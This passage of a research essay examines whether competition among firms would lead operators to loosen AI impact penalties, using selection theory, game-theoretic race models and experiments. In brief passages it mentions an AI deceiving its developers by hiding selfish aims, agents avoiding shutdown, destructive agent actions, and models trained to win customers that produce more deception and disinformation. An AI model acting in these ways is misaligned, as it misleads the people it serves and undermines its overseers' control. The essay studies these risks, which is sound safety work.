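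Operators can loosen the penalty just as fast. If an operator starts with *R* at 1 and raises it by 10% each quarter, *R* passes 4 in the fifteenth quarter. Four is the value at which the agent in the customer-records example switches to the aggressive plan.

These figures depend on how many operators decide to switch, and market results would give them little reason to. Suppose a firm's quarterly growth typically varies by 10 percentage points around its average because of new products, lost contracts and the state of the economy. A firm that compared itself with one unconstrained rival would need about 200 quarters of data before a two-point gap in growth stood out clearly from this noise. So if a disadvantage is small enough to make displacement slow, managers will not notice it in their sales.

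Operators could easily notice the drop in performance in a test, by giving the same hundred tasks to an agent with the penalty and an agent without it. So when they copy each other, they would probably go mostly by test scores instead of profits. This would make copying fast, but operators could abandon a penalty that was making them money. A test that counts only finished tasks would show that a penalty lowers the score by two points, but not that it prevents a costly accident once a year.

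If a penalty reduces performance only slightly, displacement alone would take decades, so the argument from competition has to rest mainly on firms copying their rivals and loosening their own penalties. Those decisions depend on what managers believe and what they see their rivals do. This makes the argument easier to answer, because managers may be wrong and can reverse their decisions.

### How strongly markets select

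Economists have long argued that competition weeds out firms that perform badly. Armen Alchian wrote in 1950 that firms that make a profit survive, whether or not anyone in them understands why they succeed. In 1953 Milton Friedman used a similar idea to defend the assumption that firms maximize profits, since a firm that strayed far from doing so would be unlikely to last. Alchian's standard is lower, because a firm only has to make some profit. The penalized firm that earns 8 where its rivals earn 10 would meet it.

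Measurements of productivity suggest that many firms survive with much larger handicaps. Syverson (2012), in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, reports large and persistent differences between producers even in narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, such as saw blades. Within an industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity typically gets almost twice as much output from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th percentile. If competition quickly eliminated every producer that lagged by a few percent, a gap that large could not last.

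Selection still occurs. Foster, Grim and colleagues compared several ways of measuring how much an industry's productivity grows because business moves between producers. The contribution from these shifts was significant under every method, though its size varied.

Selection is also stronger in some markets than in others. Syverson (2003), in *Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion*, argued that when buyers can easily replace one producer's goods with another's, the least productive producers can't stay in business. In data on American plants, industries with more interchangeable products had smaller productivity gaps and a more productive typical plant, as predicted.

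AI models are probably close to interchangeable, at least for customers who reach them through an API and can switch by changing a few lines of code. Many of the firms that run agents are harder to replace. A hospital or a law firm keeps its clients through location, reputation and long relationships, and few would leave because the billing agent is slow. Displacement should therefore threaten developers more than it threatens most operators.

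Markets select for profit, which can differ from productivity. Earlier researchers had usually measured productivity by revenue, which rises when a producer charges more, even if it makes no more goods. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) studied industries with separate data on prices and quantities, and found that producers with high physical productivity tended to charge less. Efficiency and strong demand each helped a producer survive, but the revenue measure had combined the two and understated both effects. A firm whose penalized agents get less done could thus survive if customers want its service enough to pay more for it.

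The evidence from manufacturing is less useful, however, for predicting whether firms will copy rivals with weaker penalties. Productivity gaps probably persist partly because good practice is hard to imitate. A plant manager can't acquire another plant's skilled staff, routines and suppliers in an afternoon, whereas an operator can raise *R* or turn off a sandbox in minutes. The survival of inefficient saw-blade makers is therefore a good reason to doubt that penalized firms would soon go bankrupt, but it gives little reason to expect them to keep their penalties.

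### Selection in a simulated market

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, directly observed selection among language-model agents. Each market had twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompt (their standing instructions). In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for any answer. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and a new agent replaced it, using a reworded version of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

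When one version of the market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Another version ignored mistakes but charged agents one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Average use fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. By the end, successful prompts in this market contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". The agents never learned what the market paid for or that they could go bankrupt, so they could not have planned these changes.

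The fall in accuracy matters for impact penalties because nobody in that market had put a price on accuracy. Agents that write out their working get more answers right but use more tokens, so selection for short answers lowered accuracy. Caution could disappear in the same way, because an agent that checks for a backup or previews a change before making it also uses more tokens. Buyers who cared only about the bill might end up with reckless agents even if they had no objection to careful ones.

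The experiment is less informative about speed. At the start of the token market, an average agent earned 100 units a round and paid 309, so its initial balance of 1,000 would have run out in the fifth round. The average agent in the other market would have lasted about as long. These agents were in a far worse position than a firm that has lost a fifth of its profit. They also couldn't trade, talk or look at one another's results, so they couldn't deliberately copy one another. Pilgrim and colleagues add that agents as inaccurate as these would probably fail wherever customers check the work.

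The same pressure can also move different models in different directions. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a game of giving, and the more successful half of each generation passed advice to the next. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. How a developer builds a model can therefore affect the outcome even when all models face the same market pressure.

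### The domestication objection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions but deny that Hendrycks's conclusion follows. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", which places evolving populations along several dimensions. Clear cases of Darwinian evolution have plenty of variation, accurate but imperfect copying, and gradual change through small steps. Other populations meet the minimal conditions but are marginal cases.

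Boudry and Friederich consider AI a marginal case of natural selection in several respects. Animals inherit traits from their parents, but developers can borrow ideas from any model, including a competitor's, so models don't have separate lines of descent. New models also often come from large redesigns. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. The most important difference is that people direct the process. Engineers foresee some of the effects of a change, and people decide which systems to release, copy and retire.

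They think domestication is a better comparison. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated when people control its reproduction. Dogs vary, inherit their traits and reproduce at different rates, as Lewontin's conditions require. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. They say Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include dog breeding, but his conclusion holds only for blind selection, which tends to produce selfish creatures. Under domestication, the result depends on what the breeders want.

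Boudry and Friederich consider the reply that a clever AI could deceive its breeders by hiding its selfish aims. They answer that this assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. For natural selection to be responsible, deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They do agree with Hendrycks that the result could be very dangerous if AI systems began to copy themselves and compete without human control, as feral animals do.

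They also note that aviation became much safer even though airlines competed hard, because passengers cared about safety and regulators demanded it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades. But they say that consumer preferences, regulation and liability must determine what the market selects for. This condition is close to denying the fourth premise, that nothing else rewards caution enough to make up for the lost performance. The aviation case supports them only to the extent that AI agents have customers who care about safety as airline passengers did.

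### When the breeders compete

The domestication objection is strong against the claim that markets will produce selfish, power-hungry AI, because operators have strong reason to get rid of an agent that ignores their instructions. It is much weaker against the claim that markets will remove impact penalties, because that can happen without selfish agents. If every operator runs a perfectly obedient agent and sets *R* high to keep up with rivals, the penalties stop working. Yet the agents are still fully domesticated, since people control which ones get copied. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Some people bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

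Hendrycks anticipated the objection in an appendix. People who seem to be in control, he argued, often choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices reflect competition more than their own wishes. He therefore saw little point in separating artificial selection from natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that the distinction matters a great deal for predicting which traits will emerge, and they are right about traits such as obedience. Yet they also accept that competition between companies can lead to results that none of them intended. A breeder of fighting dogs may prefer gentle animals, but his gentle dogs will lose, and he will either stop breeding them or leave the sport. (Whether all the breeders would be better off under a common rule is a separate question, which game theory addresses.)

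Whether a trait survives therefore depends more on who gains from it than on whether selection is blind. Competing developers will preserve traits that their customers value, such as following instructions and not deleting the customer's files. They have much less reason to preserve restraint that mainly protects other people, or restraint that discourages an agent from gaining money and computing power for its operator, as attainable utility preservation does.

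Selection also happens at more than one stage. During training, before any customer has seen the model, a developer's scoring system strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Customers and regulators then affect which models spread. By building an impact penalty into the training score rather than a setting, a developer can prevent operators from switching it off, but its customers can still move to another developer.

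Biologists joined the dispute in 2026, when Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in a scientific journal about AI systems that can evolve. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) explains that they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where nobody does. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports two of their points that bear on the speed of evolution. Unlike an animal, an AI system can pass on what it has acquired during its life, and it can improve by design without waiting for lucky mutations. An agent's *R* is an acquired trait, since an operator can change it and copy the changed agent the next day.

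Boudry responded that AI systems remain domesticated and that the danger is further off than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answered that breeding can go wrong even under human control. They argued that as systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their outward behavior, and tests of behavior may miss rare catastrophic failures. A trade-off between usefulness and controllability, they added, makes this worse. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry granted that AI breeders may not understand what happens inside their systems, but pointed out that dog breeders, who chose the animals they liked, didn't understand genetics either.

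Boudry's answer works for traits that breeders can see. They soon notice a dog that bites, but the benefit of an impact penalty may be an accident that doesn't happen. In OpenAI's simulations, the rate of destructive behavior was 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.003% for its predecessor. If these are rates per task, and each operator gives an agent 1,000 tasks before deciding whether to keep it, about 83% of operators who try Sol would see no incident, compared with 97% of those who try its predecessor. Most operators would therefore see no difference in safety between the two agents and would choose based on speed and price.

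## When rivals would all prefer restraint and when one side is simply handicapped

An operator who drops an impact penalty may still prefer that everyone use one, or may simply want an agent without it. Breeders of fighting dogs could be in either position. If they would all rather have gentle animals, a rule against fierce ones suits them all. But if one of them likes fierce dogs for their own sake, the rule makes him worse off, and the others can't persuade him by appealing to a common interest.

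Carlsmith distinguishes negative-sum dynamics from handicaps that come from what one side values. In a negative-sum dynamic, competition leaves every party worse off than some outcome they could have reached together, as in an arms race where both sides would rather keep small arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere. A handicap remains even if the competition wastes nothing. To illustrate it, he imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, which nobody who had a use for the galaxy would do. Coordination can't end a contest with locusts the way it can end an arms race, which both sides want to stop. Carlsmith is optimistic about many problems of the first kind. For the second he sees no remedy except constraining the competition itself, and he finds the amount of control this might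 take frightening.

### A game with two operators

Suppose two firms compete using AI agents. Each can keep a strict impact penalty (careful) or raise the impact allowance *R* until the penalty hardly matters (loose). The table gives the payoffs, with firm A's first.

| | B is careful | B is loose |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is loose | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by loosening and 3 by staying careful. If B is loose, A gets 2 by loosening and 1 by staying careful. So A does better by loosening in either case, and B is in the same position. Both loosen and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stayed careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm has misunderstood anything, so explaining the danger to them would not help.

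A large enough sanction would keep both firms careful. Suppose a firm that loosens loses an amount *f* through fines, lawsuits or departing customers. Loosening then yields 4 − *f* against a careful rival and 2 − *f* against a loose one, so if *f* is above 1, staying careful is better whatever the rival does. Both firms keep their impact penalties, neither incurs the sanction, and each gets 3 instead of 2, so they have reason to ask for such a rule. But a sanction of 0.9 would leave both firms loose with 1.1 each, less than the 2 they would get without a sanction.

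Suppose instead that there is no sanction and a firm that loosens alone gets only 2.5 rather than 4, perhaps because customers compare its accidents with its rival's record. A now prefers to be careful if B is careful, but still prefers to loosen if B is loose. Both firms being careful and both being loose are therefore each stable, and both firms prefer the careful outcome. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each firm needs confidence that the other will be careful. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from care and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from loosening, so care is better only if *p* is above two thirds. A sanction of 0.5, which is too small to help in the prisoner's dilemma, would lower that threshold to one third.

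Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use the same calculation to ask when AI companies will invest enough in safety. They identify five things that make a company more willing to cooperate:

- more trust that others will cooperate (*p*)
- a larger gain from cooperating together (the 3)
- a smaller loss from cooperating alone (the 1)
- a smaller gain from exploiting others' cooperation (the 4)
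- a worse result when nobody cooperates (the 2)

Trust alone makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma above, because loosening gives a payoff exactly 1 higher at every value of *p*. Trust matters only when one of the payoffs changes.

Askell and her co-authors suggest correcting false beliefs about AI development, collaborating on shared research, opening development to more oversight and rewarding companies that follow safety standards. They also point to industries that regulate themselves. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. They suggest this may be because a government regulator backs the institute and can impose real sanctions.

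They think a single round of the game makes the prospects look too bleak, because real companies meet repeatedly and can retaliate. Suppose the firms in the prisoner's dilemma play every quarter, and each stays careful until it catches the other loosening, then loosens for good. A firm that cheats gains 1 this quarter and loses 1 in every later quarter. Both firms stay careful if they value each quarter at least half as much as the one before. If a firm needs two quarters to notice that its rival has cheated, the threshold rises from 50% to about 71%.

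Askell and her co-authors acknowledge that they treat cooperation as all or nothing and assume that companies can see what others do. Neither assumption fits *R* well. A company that raises *R* from 1 to 1.1 hasn't clearly broken a promise to be careful, and its rival may never find out.

### Which game the rivals are playing

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. An impact penalty is a safe practice that may also slow a firm in a race for capability, so this classification doesn't settle which game the operators of agents with impact penalties are in.

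Researchers who study races between states disagree too. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses for safety immediately becomes less secure. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, model the race to superintelligence as an assurance game. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing to build it would raise the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the AI. A state that puts survival first should then prefer that nobody race. Roussel and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also conclude that a moratorium can serve states' interests under certain conditions. A summary from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, *The Selfish Moratorium*, leaves open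 whether those conditions hold today.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how the size of a shared danger can determine whether rivals race. Two firms each choose how fast to develop AI and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, the firms always race. If it is high, racing can't last, and an equilibrium exists in which they advance only as fast as safety does. At intermediate levels of risk, both patterns are possible, much as in the assurance game.

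In the model, two firms that are level with each other and with safety earn more by pacing themselves forever than by racing forever if the yearly risk of disaster from racing exceeds the profit growth they give up by slowing down. Suppose racing together would raise each firm's profits by 10% a year, and safety advances at 60% of full speed. Pacing then gives up 4 percentage points of growth, so it is more profitable if racing carries a risk of more than about 4% a year. (The risk grows as the firms get further ahead of safety, so this figure is the constant risk that would be equally bad for them.) Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

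The firms in this model restrain themselves because a disaster would ruin both. An agent that deletes a customer's database does not ruin its operator's competitors. For everyday side effects like this, the shared risk is probably so low that the model predicts racing.

When most of the damage falls on outsiders, the firms may not regret the race. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who cut corners earn 2 each per round, while two careful ones earn 1 each. Mutual care is better only if cutting corners also carries more than about a 13% risk of losing everything. Operators of unconstrained agents may likewise all earn more when nobody has a penalty. They would then oppose a common limit, and only the people who bear the damage would want one. If just one firm gains from a loose market, its rival might pay it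 to stay careful. For example, if B gets 3.5 instead of 2 when both are loose, mutual care leaves B 0.5 worse off and A 1 better off, so A could compensate B and still gain. Gradual disempowerment offers much less room for such deals, because the people who lose are scattered and have no one to negotiate for them.

### What makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with a single winner. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ (mu), and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters more than reducing safety. Teams also have a level of enmity, *e*. When *e* is 0, they don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as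 bad for them as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the result follows from one comparison. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds that much risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in *n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at full safety if that number is above 1. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

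| Teams | Enmity | Capabilities each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | None | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | Its own | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | Everyone's | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | None | 60% |
| 5 | 0.5 | None | 20% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous, although extra teams can reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. More surprisingly, information also increases the danger, because a team that learns it is weak takes more risks and a leader that sees a close rival cuts its own safety to stay ahead. In their newer model, Fudenberg and Koh find that transparency helps. The results differ because each team in the older model chooses its safety once and can't respond to what the others do, so it can't use information to punish cheating. Operators can change an agent's limits whenever they like, so the newer model is a better guide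 on this point.

Armstrong and his co-authors assume the argument's first premise, because in their model every unit of safety takes a unit off a team's score. They also assume that one winner takes everything, whereas many firms that run commercial agents can prosper side by side. Their model therefore fits a race to build the first extremely powerful AI better than it fits a market for office agents.

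Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let the cost of safety vary. Players buy computing power and divide it between performance, which raises their chance of winning, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. A player's safety is

*s = A · Xᵅ · p⁻ᶿ*

where *X* is the computing power spent on safety, *p* is performance, *A* is how productive safety work is, and α (alpha) is how quickly safety improves with more computing power. The exponent θ (theta) is the size of the safety tax. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the player spends more on it. If θ is zero or negative, better performance doesn't make safety harder to achieve.

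Jensen and his co-authors used the model to test whether cheaper computing power could make a race safer. A very large subsidy to one player makes the race safer because its rivals can no longer compete, so it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can do harm, even if it goes to the more cautious player, because the other player cuts corners to keep up. Subsidizing the cautious player was reliably better than subsidizing its rival only when the two held very different views of how hard safety is to achieve, and only in a version of the model where the winner alone could cause a disaster. The researchers found these patterns by solving many numerical cases and did not prove them as theorems. The results suggest that if a government gave operators of penalized agents a slight advantage, other operators could respond by loosening their agents' limits further.

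### Whether a penalized agent can copy its rivals

In these race models, a careful player could always act as a reckless one does but chooses not to. An agent with an impact penalty may not have that choice. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the relevant condition in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a comparable strategy that gains them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can decide how to use later.

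Suppose such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If the humans form 99 equal groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans keep 99% of the total. The AI's strategies are easiest to copy when they gather resources, since a well-meaning AI can make the same investments and put the money in a different account.

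Christiano listed eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail and concluded that it "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to reason with. Two of the eleven concern caution. An agent that doesn't care whether it destroys the world can take risks that others can't, and an agent with no scruples about how it gets resources may gain an advantage. He doubted that either would matter much. He discounted recklessness because he thought people who try to kill everyone are more likely to cause extinction than people who are merely careless. That reason doesn't address the smaller kinds of damage that impact penalties are also meant to prevent.

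Attainable utility preservation (AUP) conflicts directly with strategy-stealing, because it penalizes something very close to flexible influence. Suppose that buying more computing power would raise what an agent could achieve on each auxiliary goal by 6. With the penalty weight λ at 0.5, the agent loses 3 points for the purchase, so it buys only if the computing power adds more than 3 to its task reward. An unconstrained agent would buy for any gain. The penalty therefore rules out, by design, a strategy of gathering power now and finding a use for it later.

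The handicap may be smaller in practice. AUP measures what the agent can achieve, not what its owner can. If an agent's earnings go into an account it can't touch, it can make its owner rich with little penalty. This doesn't work if the agent has to control the resources itself, for instance to trade with them. Simpler limits handicap an agent even less, because a block on deleting files, for example, rules out few strategies that anyone would want to copy.

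Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, saw a similar tension in any AI that defers to its users, because an AI that respects their mistakes will lose to one that ignores them. Christiano replied that he meant an AI that follows broad wishes, such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". An agent under AUP would have trouble carrying out that instruction.

Better measures may not remove the difficulty. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, quoted in the answers to Turner's question *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, expected a strong trade-off between making a measure independent of human values, having it prevent every catastrophe, and leaving the AI useful. He thought work on impact measures had concentrated on the first two.

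Christiano's essay also offers a way around the handicap. A majority can stop a minority from using a harmful strategy instead of copying it. Operators of penalized agents could therefore each be weaker than a rival without the penalty, as long as together they were strong enough to stop that rival. But they would have to coordinate against someone who gains nothing by agreeing, which is harder than reaching a deal that suits everybody.

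### Limiting changes in the balance of power

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who posts as evhub, connected impact measures with strategy-stealing in a response to Turner's work. He doubted that adding a penalty to an agent's training would do much to make it safe. He was more interested in using the mathematics of AUP to test whether a method of pursuing goals is value-neutral, meaning that it serves all goals about equally well. If everyone used such a method, the balance of influence between people with different values would stay the same. His measure is

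*neutrality(f, Y) = stdev { V_y(f(y)) − V_y(no-op) | y ∈ Y }*

Here *Y* is a set of goals and *y* is one of them. The method *f* takes a goal and returns a policy, *f(y)*, for pursuing it. *V_y* is the total value a policy is expected to produce, as judged by goal *y*, with later value counting for less. "No-op" is the policy of doing nothing. The difference is how much the method helps goal *y*, and stdev is the standard deviation of these differences across all the goals. A result of zero means the method helps every goal equally.

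AUP instead averages the sizes of the changes, so the two measures can rank the same methods in opposite orders. A method that improves three goals by 5 each has an average impact of 5 and a standard deviation of 0, which is a perfect neutrality score. A method that improves one of the three goals by 9 and leaves the others unchanged has a lower average impact, 3, but a higher standard deviation, about 4.2.

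A limit based on neutrality might therefore handicap an agent less in a competitive market. Hubinger suggested letting an agent use any strategy it could show to be value-neutral, even one its overseers would find hard to evaluate. The agent could then grow as fast as its rivals, provided the same method would serve other people's goals equally well. But this measure gives up some of AUP's protection. As a commenter pointed out, avoiding shutdown helps an agent with almost any goal, so it may count as neutral. Hubinger acknowledged that he had been conflating how resources are divided among all agents with whether a single AI serves different goals equally well. He also listed practical obstacles, including the need to estimate a policy's value across situations that nobody can sample in advance.

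### Christiano's doubt and the case for a coalition

Christiano raised a more basic doubt about impact penalties, which Turner quoted in his list of reasons for pessimism. Christiano thought disaster would most likely be gradual. In his scenario, AI makes the world change faster and become more complicated, people understand less and less of it, and nobody feels able to pause because they don't believe others will wait. People in that position would want AI to help them negotiate, enforce agreements and improve institutions, and he asked what "low impact" could mean for such work. He thought people would need low impact if they could build an AI that transforms the world "but we have all decided not to", and the remaining danger was transforming it by accident. He considered this situation coherent but unlikely.

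If he is right, impact penalties can't bring about the restraint they depend on. They could still be useful to a coalition that had agreed on restraint for other reasons, and such a coalition is a little easier to imagine now than when he wrote. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several rival companies voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. These calls did not create a binding agreement.

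A coalition could use penalties to keep its members' agents from breaking the agreement by accident. A maximum value of *R* would be a more precise promise than "develop responsibly", and inspectors could check it. They would also have to check the impact measure, since an operator could keep *R* at 1 and redefine impact so that hardly anything counts. The coalition would still need agents for jobs that require a large impact, such as finding and stopping violators. Wei Dai argued in his answer to Turner that AUP aims only to prevent catastrophes, so an agent that is safe only because of AUP could still do lesser harm in everyday work, such as inventing a better widget.

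Turner replied to Christiano that limiting how far each agent can push the world would at least slow the change. He hoped for a measure under which many agents together could never have more impact than the sum of their individual limits. Even with such a measure, a million agents, each with an allowance of 1, could have a combined impact of a million. The coalition would have to limit the total as well, because an operator barred from doubling *R* could run twice as many agents instead.

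## Experiments on whether competition wears down restraint

Experiments can check how people and AI agents actually behave when restraint puts them at a disadvantage, while race models predict how rivals would behave if they calculated well. The cleanest test would compare how careful participants are on the same task with and without a competitor. Few experiments on AI do this, and none of those below pits an agent with a formal impact penalty against an agent without one in a market. These experiments test related questions, such as whether a model trained to win customers starts to mislead them.

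### Markets and moral choices

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech gave people a choice between taking €10 and saving a mouse's life. The mice were real, left over from animal research, and would have died if nobody had saved them. Among people who chose alone, 46.0% took the money. In another version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and a mouse died if they reached a deal. In that version, 72.2% of sellers accepted €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that market interaction tends to lower people's moral values.

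Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, pointed out that the two groups also differed in repetition, since the people who chose alone did so once, while the buyers and sellers bargained for ten rounds. The new experiment therefore tested all four combinations of market or no market and one round or ten. Instead of a mouse's life, it used a donation of 60 Swiss francs (about $65) for a leprosy patient's surgery in India, which the experimenters made only if participants turned down money for themselves. The table shows the share of people who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

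| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing a single round without a market to ten rounds with a market reproduces Falk and Szech's result. But when both conditions have the same number of rounds, the market makes no significant difference.

Repetition had such a large effect partly because of how the researchers counted. Like Falk and Szech, they classified people by the lowest price they accepted in any round, so accepting a low price once in ten rounds was enough to count as willing to take the money. When they used each person's median price instead, the ten-round shares fell to about 57% both with and without a market, still well above the one-round figures. In the ten-round version without a market, about 40% of people never changed their price, and they were no more willing to take the money than people who chose only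 once. Among those whose price did change, 89.5% would take 10 francs or less going by their lowest price, but only 42.1% going by their highest.

Operators of AI agents also face the same choice many times, since they can reconsider a penalty whenever a job runs late. A firm that keeps its limits nine times out of ten may do irreversible damage the tenth time, even if it has no competitors.

These results are weak evidence about competition itself, because each seller bargained with only one buyer and couldn't lose the sale to a less scrupulous rival. The Adam Smith Institute's *Markets make us better people* discusses an experiment by Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), which tested whether concern for social responsibility lasts when people trade repeatedly in a laboratory product market. Sellers could produce cheaply and harm a third party, or spend more to avoid the harm. Many buyers and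 sellers kept choosing the more expensive product even when more sellers competed, but people cared less about the harm in the market than outside it.

*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of competition with 45 experimental designs from different research teams. On average, competition made people behave slightly less morally. But the estimated effects varied across designs much more than chance would explain, so a single experiment can be a poor guide to the general effect. The AI experiments call for the same caution, since most use only one kind of task.

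### Choices in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han had pairs of people play rival technology companies. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or cut corners and move one and a half. Cutting corners also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front won 100 units, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, and the risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had cut corners. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%.

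The prize made a small advantage decisive. In a race of nine rounds (the expected length) with a maximum risk of 90% and a rival who is always careful, a player who is also always careful ties and earns 59 units. A player who cuts corners once wins the whole prize, has a 10% risk of a setback and earns about 99 units on average. Like the winner-take-all model of Armstrong and colleagues, this setup doesn't match the market for office agents well.

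People cut corners in 64% of rounds when the maximum risk was 10%, and in 56% when it was either 60% or 90%. Before collecting the data, Domingos and Han had wrongly predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. They also measured each person's general appetite for risk by offering a choice of gambles, but it didn't predict who would cut corners.

The rival's last move was a better predictor of whether a player would cut corners. If the rival had just cut corners, the odds that the player would do the same were about 2.4 times as high. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been careful, the one who was behind was more likely to cut corners next, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for each player's first move. Both patterns come from exploratory analysis that the researchers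 did after their main predictions failed.

Matching a rival's last move can also protect restraint, because players tended to be careful after their rival was. But they could do this only because they could see each other's choices in the game. An operator usually can't see how strict a competitor's impact penalty is, and may underestimate it.

Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how many people would have cut corners without one. The extra 1.4 units per round gave people some reason to cut corners even without a rival, though the prize was worth far more.

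Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same race, and also tested versions with three to five players. Models that cut corners about equally often could still respond very differently to risk, to their rivals' moves and to being behind. The effect of adding competitors varied by model. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated payoffs. Presenting the same game in a different format could also change models' later choices. These results don't support a general claim about how AI agents behave in races.

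### Training models to win customers and votes

A developer can also build competition into a model's training by reinforcing the outputs that win. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real electronics products, campaign statements for real political candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and another language model simulated 20 readers who chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

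El and Zou report that sales rose by 6.3% after training, while deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%. Candidates' vote share went up by 4.9%, but disinformation in their statements went up by 22.3% and populist rhetoric by 12.5%. On social media, engagement grew by 7.5%, disinformation by 188.6% and encouragement of harmful behavior by 16.3%.

The "6.3%" means that readers preferred the trained model's pitch to the original model's in about 56.3% of comparisons, or 6.3 percentage points more than half. The increases in harm are relative to starting rates that were often very low. For sales and elections, the summary also combines figures from different training runs, while the table keeps each run's figures together.

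| Task and model | Training method | Win rate above 50% (points) | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Winning versions | 6.3 | False product claims | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Winning versions and comments | 5.9 | False product claims | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | Winning versions | 0.1 | False product claims | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Elections, Llama | Winning versions and comments | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
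| Social media, Qwen | Winning versions and comments | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
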